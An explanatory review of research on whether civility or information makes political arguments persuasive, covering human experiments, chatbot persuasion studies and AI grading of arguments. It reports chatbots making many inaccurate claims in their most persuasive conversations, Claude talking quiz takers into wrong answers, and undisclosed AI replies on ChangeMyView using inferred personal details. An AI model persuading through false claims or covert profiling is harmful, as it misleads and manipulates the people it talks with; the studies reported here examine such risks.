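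Participants rated the rude discussions 0.83 standard deviations lower on politeness, but those discussions were not significantly less persuasive overall. Across the experiment, 41% of participants shifted toward the message and 26% shifted away from it. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the excess suggests that the arguments persuaded some people, an effect that rudeness could have weakened.

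The second study was preregistered. Its 1,845 American participants read three tweets by an invented independent candidate for Congress, who argued for or against requiring parental consent for gender transitions in teenagers. The civil candidate wrote that he knew some people might disagree, while the uncivil one called every other opinion "just bullshit". Civility again made no significant difference to persuasion. The gap was 0.04 standard deviations across all messages and 0.07 for messages that opposed the participant's view. Opinions were much more stable than in Switzerland, with 74% of participants giving the same answer twice, so there was less opinion change for tone to influence.

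The researchers had predicted that incivility would make messages less persuasive, and they suggest why their comparison might have hidden this effect. Reading in the polite opening that disagreement was legitimate may have made people more comfortable keeping their own view. If so, that wording would have offset some of the persuasive benefit of not being rude. The same problem affects receptiveness in general, since acknowledging the other side is one of its main techniques. An experiment with a polite opening that didn't mention other views could test this.

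*Sincerity Over Accuracy* (Vargiu and Nai, 2022), an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, gives some support to the view that civility persuades. Americans read a statement about supervised drug-injection sites from an invented British council candidate who opposed their own view. One version was rude and simple ("My opponent and his friends must be nuts"), and the other was civil and elaborate. The rude candidate seemed less sincere and persuaded slightly less, the opposite of what the researchers expected, though the difference in persuasion narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

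In an exploratory analysis, the rude and simple style lowered ratings of the candidate's reasonableness by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. People who gave higher ratings had also changed their opinions more. The lower ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in persuasion. If tone caused that difference, the result would count against the idea that ratings can fall while persuasion stays the same.

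But the civil statement was also better argued. It cited studies linking injection sites to specific crimes, while the rude statement only asserted that more sites mean more crime, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from tone. The causal order is also uncertain, since people who had changed their minds would naturally call the argument reasonable. However, Vargiu and Nai left out 44 people whose opinions had moved away from the message. If rudeness drove some of them away, the result understates how much rudeness hurt persuasion.

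### Conversations and debates

Reading one message is very different from arguing with someone. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, studied live text conversations between Americans who disagreed about gun regulation. The 1,574 participants had conversations that averaged 12 messages. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, which on every other turn offered three ways to rephrase the message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. People could send any of these, edit them or keep their own words, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

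The accepted messages covered the same topics as the originals but contained more acknowledgement, agreement and hedging. Partners who received at least one rephrased message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns in general also rose, by 2.5 points overall and by about 6 points in conversations that ran to their full length.

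Attitudes to gun regulation shifted slightly on average, but no more in conversations with AI help than in those without. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because it suggested that AI could improve political conversations without pushing people toward a particular view. Their tool wasn't designed to persuade, and a person who uses part of a message to restate the partner's position has less room to argue for their own. The study also compared ordinary messages with more courteous ones, so it doesn't show how either would compare with insults.

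Politicians' tone may affect onlookers differently from opponents. Lutzke, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *All atwitter about climate change*, showed 1,831 American Twitter users an exchange between a Democrat and a Republican about a climate policy. The researchers varied whether the politicians were civil and whether their tweets were informative. When the politicians were civil, readers liked them better, generally rated the arguments as stronger and thought they had learned more. Neither civility nor informativeness changed support for the policy.

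This looks like the same split between ratings and persuasion, but the design makes it weaker evidence than the Swiss and American experiments. According to Ocean Oculus' *Do polite, informative social media conversations influence policy support?*, the two politicians were always either both civil or both uncivil. If civility makes any argument more persuasive, the Democrat's civil tweets could raise support for the policy by two extra points while the Republican's lower it by two extra points, leaving overall support unchanged. To test persuasion, the researchers would have needed to make one politician civil and the other uncivil.

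### Audiences that respond differently

The average effect can be near zero even when there are large effects in opposite directions on different readers. If a rude opening made an argument 0.8 points more persuasive for a fifth of readers and 0.2 points less persuasive for everyone else, the average effect would be zero. The rude opening would still be a good choice for a politician who only needed to win over that fifth.

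Vargiu and colleagues tested whether incivility persuades some people more than others. They expected it to work better on people with populist attitudes, who tend to see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite and may welcome a politician who breaks the elite's rules. They also examined eight personality traits, including agreeableness and the three "dark" traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which they measured with short questionnaires in the general population, not by clinical diagnosis. The table gives p-values for the results suggesting that incivility was relatively more persuasive for people with a given trait. It also includes the failed prediction for Swiss populists.

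| Trait | Switzerland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Populist attitudes | No effect (0.208) | All messages (0.016), opposing messages (0.057) |
| Low agreeableness | None reported | All messages (0.031), opposing messages (0.013) |
| Psychopathy | All messages (0.098), opposing messages (0.052) | Opposing messages (0.096) |
| Machiavellianism | Opposing messages (0.053) | None reported |

None of the results in the Swiss column, and none of the results for dark traits, are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers tested eight personality traits on all messages, on opposing messages and on agreeing messages, which makes 24 tests in each country. If personality made no difference, about 2.4 of these tests would still produce a p-value below 0.10 by chance, and the researchers report three in each country. The result for psychopathy deserves slightly more weight, because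 it went in the same direction in both countries and the researchers had preregistered a prediction about dark traits before the American study.

The American result for populist attitudes is stronger, since the prediction was preregistered and the result passed the usual threshold. Incivility made almost no difference on average, so if it helped with the most populist Americans, it probably hurt with the least populist ones. Civility would then have a real benefit for that part of the audience. Vargiu and colleagues suggest that the result didn't appear in Switzerland because hostility to the establishment is weaker there and a populist party already shares power. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their issues, formats and samples, and chance could explain the different results too.

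Populists may also perceive uncivil messages as milder than other readers do. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, people with populist leanings tended to see less incivility in the same attacks. A reader who hardly notices an insult has little reason to resist the argument that comes with it. That would explain why incivility doesn't put populists off, but not why it might attract them.

The effect of political ideology is less consistent. In the experiment on injection sites, the rude and simple style lowered reasonableness ratings by 0.73 points among people well to the left and 0.34 among people well to the right. But everyone read an argument against their own position, and liberals were probably more likely to support the sites, so the two groups tended to read different arguments. Lutzke and colleagues found that the effects of civility did not depend on readers' politics. Heide-Jørgensen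 and colleagues found few differences by gender, age, education, party or ideology in how people answered the replies.

*The "Nasty Effect"* reports that uncivil blog comments about nanotechnology could polarise readers' views of its risks, depending on how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology. An experimenter who looked only at the average effect could easily miss this.

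Vargiu and colleagues say most of the evidence suggests that people generally penalise incivility from their own party as much as from the other party, citing Druckman and colleagues (2019) on partisan media, among others. In the Swiss experiment, rude messages that agreed with participants were also slightly less persuasive than polite ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people judge offenders in their own group harshly to protect the group's image. But the American experiment didn't reproduce the result, and in both countries the messages agreed with readers, though they didn't necessarily come from the readers' party.

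### How small an effect these studies could miss

When an experiment finds no significant difference, the true effect may be zero or may just be too small for the sample to reveal. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For a comparison between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

> 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

in standard deviations. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection. The table applies this formula to the experiments that measured opinions, assuming that researchers split people evenly between civil and uncivil versions.

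| Comparison | People | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, all replies | 3,230 | 0.10 |
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, replies with evidence | about 1,615 | 0.14 |
| Vargiu and colleagues, United States | 1,845 | 0.13 |
| Vargiu and colleagues, United States, opposing messages | 880 | 0.19 |
| Vargiu and colleagues, Switzerland | 1,340 | 0.15 |
| Lutzke and colleagues | 1,831 | 0.13 |
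| Argyle and colleagues, partners compared with control | about 1,180 | 0.17 |

The last row also assumes that half the pairs had AI help. The first row agrees with what Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues calculated in advance, that 3,200 people would be enough to detect an effect of five percentage points. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, five points is 0.10 standard deviations.

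All these effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but a single argument doesn't move people far either. Suppose that opinions about closing the high street have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the neighbour's argument shifts them by 7 points when it is civil. Rudeness could reduce that shift by 0.10 standard deviations, or 2.5 points, which is more than a third, and even the largest experiment would have a one in five chance of missing the difference. The problem is smaller for studies that measured each person's change of opinion, because changes usually vary less from person to person than opinions do.

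The test statistic that Vargiu and colleagues report for the United States implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect on persuasion that runs from about 0.05 standard deviations in one direction to 0.13 in the other. This is consistent with a modest benefit from civility, but it rules out one anywhere near the size of the effect on how people judged the message. The same American readers rated the rude tweets 1.5 standard deviations more uncivil.

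Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' results on participants' positions are harder to interpret than the sample size suggests. Half the participants read a reply that expressed emotion and gave no argument for tone to make more or less persuasive. The half who read evidence are a better test, but in that group the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect rises to 0.14. Evidence also moved positions no more than expressions of anger or sadness did. Perhaps one or two sentences of evidence weren't enough to move anyone on an issue they cared about, so a respectful tone had no persuasive effect to strengthen.

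The researchers acknowledge that participants chose their own issues and may have held unusually firm opinions, but argue that these are the opinions that matter because people mostly debate issues they care about online. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a guide to online debate, but it doesn't show that tone is unimportant when people are less committed. The Swiss experiment is better evidence on that question because its researchers chose relatively new issues and participants' opinions did change. It also found no overall effect of tone, though its sample was smaller.

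### Whether civility pays off later

All these experiments measured opinions after a single message, exchange or conversation. Participants also had a reason to keep reading, since they had agreed to take part and were usually paid. Outside an experiment, a resident who is called a moron can stop reading, block the neighbour or avoid the subject from then on. The experiments are therefore a poor test of whether civility keeps people willing to talk, the indirect benefit that Minson, Hagmann and Luo's vaccine research suggested.

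Suppose 60% of people would talk again with a civil opponent and 40% with a rude one, and a second conversation moves those who have it by an average of 2 points. Averaged over the whole group, the second conversation would add 1.2 points for the civil opponent and 0.8 for the rude one. None of these experiments could have detected that 50% advantage.

There is some evidence against a delayed benefit. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants nearly three months later and found no sign that the improvements had lasted, which suggests that one courteous conversation creates little lasting goodwill. In Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, people who read a respectful reply were no more likely to click for further information. But the link led to a search page about the topic, and willingness to search the web is only loosely related to willingness to hear more from the same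 person.

Rudeness might also attract listeners whom civility would not. Vargiu and colleagues cite research in which incivility attracted attention, increased interest in politics and entertained people. A sarcastic post might make its target stop reading but draw in many onlookers, and an experiment in which everyone reads the message would miss both effects. Researchers could measure them by letting people choose whose messages to read over several weeks and then asking for their opinions.

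Lutzke and colleagues also think civility is likely to have a delayed benefit. They suggest, in a passage that Ocean Oculus quotes, that people's perceptions of arguments and politicians probably matter for winning support over time. They also raise an ethical concern that courtesy may give people "a false sense of feeling informed", since readers of the civil debate thought they had learned more.

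## The case that information, not manner, does the persuading

If tone hardly changes minds, the obvious candidate for what does is the information in an argument. Most of the recent evidence for this view comes from large experiments with chatbots. Researchers who have varied how chatbots argue tend to conclude that claims and evidence persuade people, and that courtesy adds little. Because chatbots are nearly always polite, it is easy to credit their manners when they persuade somebody.

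Researchers have long disagreed about whether facts can persuade people. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people defend the views of the groups they belong to, so a persuader should do better with a story or an appeal to the audience's values than with statistics. But some experiments have found that new information shifts people's views in the direction it supports, whatever they believed beforehand. Chatbots let researchers test these ideas against each other in far more conversations than human persuaders could manage.

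### Eight ways to tell a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

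For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. A prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before it starts.

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
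| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the British Parliament |
| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy suggested |

Models given the information prompt moved opinions 10.6 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

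The deep canvassing result bears most directly on civility because the technique is close to receptiveness. The persuader shows interest in the other person's view before disagreeing with it. Human canvassers have changed attitudes this way on the doorstep, but it made these chatbots less persuasive. One possible reason is that conversations were limited to ten turns, so turns spent listening left fewer for arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the strategies may suit people better than machines, since a sympathetic chatbot may seem less sincere than a sympathetic person.

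### From the number of claims to a change of opinion

To find out why the information prompt did best, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, picked out 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

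Comparing individual conversations with many and few claims would have been misleading. A curious person may ask more questions, draw out more claims and also be readier to reconsider. But because the researchers assigned prompts at random, each prompt's group should have contained about the same share of curious people. They therefore compared whole groups, using the average number of claims and the average final opinion under each prompt. Suppose that one prompt produces 6 claims per conversation and leaves opinions 8 points above the control group, while another produces 14 claims and leaves them 10.4 points above. Each extra claim then goes with

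> (10.4 − 8) ÷ (14 − 6) = 0.3 points

of extra persuasion. This is also the figure that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their data, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38. The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, because eight prompts give few points to compare. In a wider analysis that also covered differences in models, training and personalisation, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that these conditions produced. Among models that commercial developers had trained, it accounted for 75%.

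The weak step in this reasoning is that the researchers randomised prompts, not claims. A model prompted to supply evidence may also write more or sound more expert. The slope gives the effect of an extra claim only if prompts change opinions solely through the number of claims.

One of the study's results suggests this isn't quite true. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates. For open-source models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims should have added only about 0.35 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The chosen replies may have had better evidence, answered the person's worries more directly, or had a better manner.

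There is a little evidence against the last possibility. The researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the models did not become significantly more persuasive. If those conversations had shared a persuasive manner, the models should have learned it. But some of the conversations probably succeeded because of who was listening, and a model can't learn that by copying the text.

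### Claims that persuade and are false

An information-dense argument can leave people misinformed, because false claims count toward its density too. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%. The researchers also selected the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

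This doesn't mean that falsehoods were what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence for Rand's view is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

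Even so, the false claims make it harder to separate information from manner. Few people check a statistic in the middle of a conversation. If the neighbour says that 71% of shoppers come by bus, the resident may be persuaded partly because quoting the figure makes the neighbour sound well informed. Persuasion also rose with how much participants felt they had learned, which may differ from what they actually learned.

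### Taking the politeness out

The most direct test of whether a chatbot's politeness persuades people comes from research on conspiracy theories. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes the original experiments, in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories talk with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, belief in the person's chosen theory had fallen by 20% on average, and it stayed down for at least two months. The chatbot was extremely courteous. It told someone who thought aliens had visited a Miami shopping mall that it appreciated their perspective, then explained why so many police might have turned up.

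Costello, Pennycook and Rand then varied the conversation in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the treatment. The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew that it wanted to change their minds and when they were told to debate it. It also worked when it was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared in only one version, where the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. That chatbot could still be friendly, so friendliness alone evidently wasn't enough. When the researchers analysed the chatbot's tactics, only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief.

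Rand told Nieman Lab about a follow-up on politeness, which may be the facts-only version of the same experiment. The researchers told the model to stop building rapport and just present the facts, and it worked as well as before. Rand concluded that politeness was not the key, but guessed that the chatbot "would work less well if it was outright rude". The follow-up didn't test that. It removed remarks like "I can see why you worry about the shops" in the high-street example, but didn't add insults like "genius", so the chatbot may still have been civil.

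The groups were also fairly small, with about 162 people per version if the researchers divided participants evenly. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.31 standard deviations or more. Measuring each person's belief before and after would make smaller differences detectable, but rapport could still have had a small effect that the experiment didn't detect.

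Evidence is also unusually well suited to arguments about conspiracy theories. Whether aliens came to Miami is a factual question, and the believer has usually given reasons that a chatbot can answer one by one. Facts about bus passengers can settle less of the argument over the high street, because people who agree on every number may still disagree about how much a quiet street is worth.

### Politeness and evidence in election campaigns

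Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied people's preferences between political candidates, which are hard to change. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do.

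The researchers also found that the models' use of politeness and fact-based argument was associated with greater persuasion, while their attempts to make people angry were not. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarizes recent research as showing that chatbots did best in calm, evidence-oriented dialogue that acknowledged people's concerns. By that description, civility and information seem to deserve equal credit.

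But nobody had assigned politeness at random. A referee of an earlier version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* called its evidence on strategies correlational and asked for an experiment that randomised them, according to the paper's peer-review file. Voters who are warm and open to persuasion may draw warmer replies from a chatbot, so politeness would correlate with persuasion even if it had no effect. The correlation between facts and persuasion has the same problem.

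The effect of facts, however, has also been tested experimentally. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, explain that Lin and colleagues barred some models from using facts and evidence, which made them less persuasive. The case that evidence persuades is therefore based partly on random assignment, while the case for politeness is based only on correlation.

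Chen and colleagues point out that the ban may have made the models worse at arguing in general. Without mentioning buses or deliveries, for example, the neighbour would have almost no argument left for closing the street. The test shows that an argument needs some content, which few believers in civility would deny. It is weaker evidence that adding one more fact to an argument that already has several would help more than adding a kind word.

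### Confidence is also a kind of manner

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading others. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a human or AI partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. On about half the questions, the partner had to argue for the wrong answer.

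Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers, succeeding 45.7% of the time compared with 35.4% for people. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14, so Claude had much more room for information. But the researchers could not show that length explained the result after controlling for other features of the language.

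They also counted hedges such as "maybe", which are among the markers of receptiveness. Claude hedged less than people did, but hedging made no significant difference to whether quiz takers went along with a persuader. Only Claude's use of words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", helped to explain its advantage, accounting statistically for 1.4 of the 7.9 points in that analysis. Quiz takers also complied more when persuaders used more positive language, but Claude was no more positive than the human persuaders, so this doesn't explain its advantage.

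This finding fits badly with a simple contrast between information and manner, because certainty is part of manner. But certainty differs from incivility, since someone can be sure that the shops will survive and say so politely. The finding is also exploratory, and a word count ignores how people use the words. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, used words expressing certainty even more than Claude but did not significantly outperform people overall.

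Confidence also seems to become less persuasive over time when the information behind it is bad. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They had apparently noticed that it was wrong and trusted it less afterwards.

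A field experiment on ChangeMyView gives another reason to doubt that chatbots persuade people through an especially good manner. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts from late 2024 to early 2025 and kept the 478 posts that nobody later deleted. Some replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten rules.

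| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal details about the poster | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on delta-winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

A university ethics committee had approved the study, but the researchers did not tell users they were arguing with AI. For some replies, a model inferred the poster's age, ethnicity and politics from their past comments. The forum's moderators objected that this was manipulation without consent. The researchers had planned to disclose the experiment afterwards, and they argued that the public needed to know how persuasive AI accounts could be.

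Replies from AI trained on successful comments were about half as successful as replies from AI without that training. If chatbots won deltas by arguing the way the forum does, we would expect the training to help. But the trained replies all came from a version of GPT-4o, while the others came from a mixture of three models, so differences in ability could explain some of the gap. *Can AI Change Your View?* also reports no measure of how civil the replies were or how many claims they contained, so it shows that AI can win deltas but not how it does so.

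### When more evidence did not help

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest challenge to the information account. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in all, using Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt with newer models. The topics were whether to raise the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college fees. In the first experiment, the basic prompt increased the share of people on the model's side by 21.0 percentage points on immigration, and the information prompt increased it by 19.6. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.3 and 13.9. A 27% gain like the one in Britain would have added almost 6 points on immigration, which is outside the margin of error.

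The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The gains are small compared with their margins of error, so the loss for the two GPT models is the clearest pattern. The same prompt had helped earlier OpenAI models in Britain.

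The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies on a scale from 1 to 5. Using named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Affirming people's concerns was associated with more change, and rebutting them with less. Each extra point for rebuttal was associated with 0.33 points less movement on a five-point opinion scale. This is roughly what someone who believes civility persuades would predict, and the opposite of what someone who believes information persuades would expect.

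These correlations have the same flaw as those in the election study. People's reactions affect what a chatbot does, because it has more to rebut when they resist an argument and more to affirm when they are starting to agree. The strategy most strongly associated with persuasion was suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, but a model may do that only once someone agrees with it. The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, not how many checkable claims it contained, and a model can make a dozen factual claims without naming a source.

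The randomised comparison between prompts is harder to explain away. The information prompt may have added little on two familiar issues because the models already knew the main facts and used them under either prompt. New facts could matter more across hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar. Or the information prompt may have displaced an effective way of persuading people that the newer GPT models already used. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 suggested actions far more than other models did. Either way, asking a chatbot for more evidence doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

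Evidence also failed to stand out in the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, moving people's positions no more than expressions of anger or sadness did. This is close to what the British estimate would predict, although the two results seem to conflict. One or two sentences of evidence might contain two checkable claims. At 0.3 points each, they would move opinions by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.02 standard deviations, about a quarter of the smallest effect even the full experiment could reliably detect.

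The people in that experiment had also picked their own issues and had probably already heard the main facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues assigned issues at random. The comparison groups differ as well. Most of the 10.6 points for the information prompt comes from having a persuasive conversation instead of none. The prompt's advantage over the basic prompt was only 2.3 points, and this is the kind of difference that an experiment comparing evidence with emotion measures.

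*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) made arguments more or less emotional while trying to preserve their meaning. People's ratings of how convincing the arguments were stayed the same in over half of cases, and when the ratings changed, emotion raised them more often than it lowered them. These ratings may not carry over to attitudes, but they are a reason not to assume that an emotional reply lacks substance.

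The length of the exchange is a less certain explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two of their models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. If longer exchanges help mainly by making room for more claims, the results could differ partly because some conversations add more claims than others.

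### The rude chatbot that nobody tested

These studies almost always compare a polite chatbot with another polite or neutral one. None of the eight prompts in the British experiments asked for insults. The conspiracy researchers removed rapport without adding contempt, and a referee for the election study remarked on how civil its chatbots were. If nearly every conversation has roughly the same tone, tone can't explain much of the variation in persuasion, even if it matters a lot.

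The information effect is also small enough that manner could matter as much. The best prompt in the British study beat the basic one by 2.3 points, and the experiments on tone could easily have missed a loss of that size from rudeness.

Manner could also affect persuasion by changing how much information people hear. In the British study, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims over seven turns, or about 0.8 per turn. If an insult made someone leave after two turns, they would miss about four claims, or 1.2 points at 0.3 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will sit through long, demanding conversations about politics outside a survey. An experiment could measure both the direct effect of tone and the effect of people leaving early by giving polite and rude chatbots the same facts and letting people leave whenever they liked.

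## The case for letting AI grade persuasiveness

Experiments on persuasion need many participants. The British chatbot experiments recruited almost 77,000 and still tested only eight prompts and 19 models. Supporters of AI grading think a language model could stand in for many of them. Researchers could then test far more arguments, including some that nobody should try on the public.

### Why evaluators want AI graders

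Collecting ratings is easier than measuring attitude change, but it still takes a lot of work. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared AI graders with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. The speeches average 614 words, so at 240 words a minute the raters spent about 400 hours on reading alone. Asking them a different question would require all that reading again.

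Models make it easy to repeat judgements many times. Ocampo and colleagues had their 12 models compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on all three aspects of quality. They tried three styles of instruction with each model and ran everything three times, for a total of about 4.5 million judgements.

In the same runs, the repeatability of AI grades varied by model. When the instructions included examples, Meta's Llama-70B gave the same answer all three times for every pair, while Mistral-22B did so for only 35% of pairs. But repeatable grades can still be inaccurate. The smaller Mistral-7B never changed its answers, yet with the simplest instructions it matched human choices only 27% of the time, less than the 36% expected from random guessing.

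AI grading also allows tests that would be difficult or unethical to run on people, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, a comparison of nine automated methods. If a company used volunteers to test whether its model could talk someone into joining a violent movement, and the model succeeded, the test would have caused harm. Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, instead had models argue with simulated persuadees about topics such as incitement and radicalisation, while another model identified the attempts to persuade. Simulation also avoids the consent problem that made ChangeMyView's moderators object to the Zurich experiment.

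### Scoring an argument against a rubric

The simplest rubric is a single question. Sternlicht and colleagues told models to imagine sitting in the audience of a debate and to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that a speech was a good opening speech for its side.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models persuade people with different personalities, uses a longer rubric that describes what the scores mean. Its grader gives each conversation three scores from 1 to 9, for the quality of the persuader's arguments, how well they suit the particular person, and their effect on that person's attitude. An effect score of 1 means the person's attitude stayed the same or hardened, 5 means they moved toward the persuader's view but have reservations, and 9 means they accept it completely.

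Researchers can reduce random variation by asking more than once. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, graded parliamentary speeches in this way:

1. A model turns the written definition of one quality, such as giving reasons, into a list of steps for judging it.
2. It applies the steps to a speech, explains its judgement and gives a score.
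3. It scores the speech five times, and the middle score counts.
4. Three other models do the same. The final score is the middle of the four models' scores, or the lower of the two middle ones if they differ by a point.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

It is often easier to say which of two arguments is better than to give either of them a mark. In Ocampo and colleagues' procedure, a model answers "A", "B" or "Tie" for each pair, and the majority answer from three runs counts. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these answers into a ranking. It gives each argument *i* a positive number γᵢ, its strength, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating another argument *j* is

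> P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Three arguments for closing the high street are that most customers come on foot or by bus, that deliveries could arrive before ten, and that the air would be cleaner. Suppose a grader picks the bus argument over the delivery argument in 20 of 30 comparisons, and the delivery argument over the air argument in 20 of another 30. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the air argument can have a strength of 1. The delivery argument then has a strength of 2, because 2 ÷ (2 + 1) is two-thirds, and the bus argument has a strength of 4, because 4 ÷ (4 + 2) is also two-thirds. The model predicts that the bus argument would beat the air argument 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of the time, even though the grader never compared them.

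This saves a lot of work when there are many arguments. Ocampo and colleagues' dataset has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Those make about 40,000 possible same-topic pairs, but the ranking needed only about a third of them.

Graders are not always consistent. If this one also compared the bus and air arguments and chose each 15 times out of 30, no set of strengths would fit all the results. The usual method finds the strengths that make the results most likely, which here are about 1.57 for buses, 1.25 for deliveries and 1 for air. The bus argument still comes first, but its predicted chance of beating the air argument drops to 61%. These numbers describe the grader's choices, so a strength of 4 doesn't mean that an argument would persuade four times as many people as one with a strength of 1.

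### Training a scorer on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on judgements that people have already made. *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used two IBM datasets in which at least ten people had said whether they would recommend each argument to others. Each argument's quality score is roughly the share who said yes, with more weight given to reliable annotators.

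Their grader first invents several experts relevant to the argument. For an argument that banning cannabis violates personal rights, it created a legal scholar, a public health expert, a sociologist and an economist. It listed the argument's strengths and weaknesses from each expert's point of view and gave scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.71. The average was 0.763, close to the human score of 0.755.

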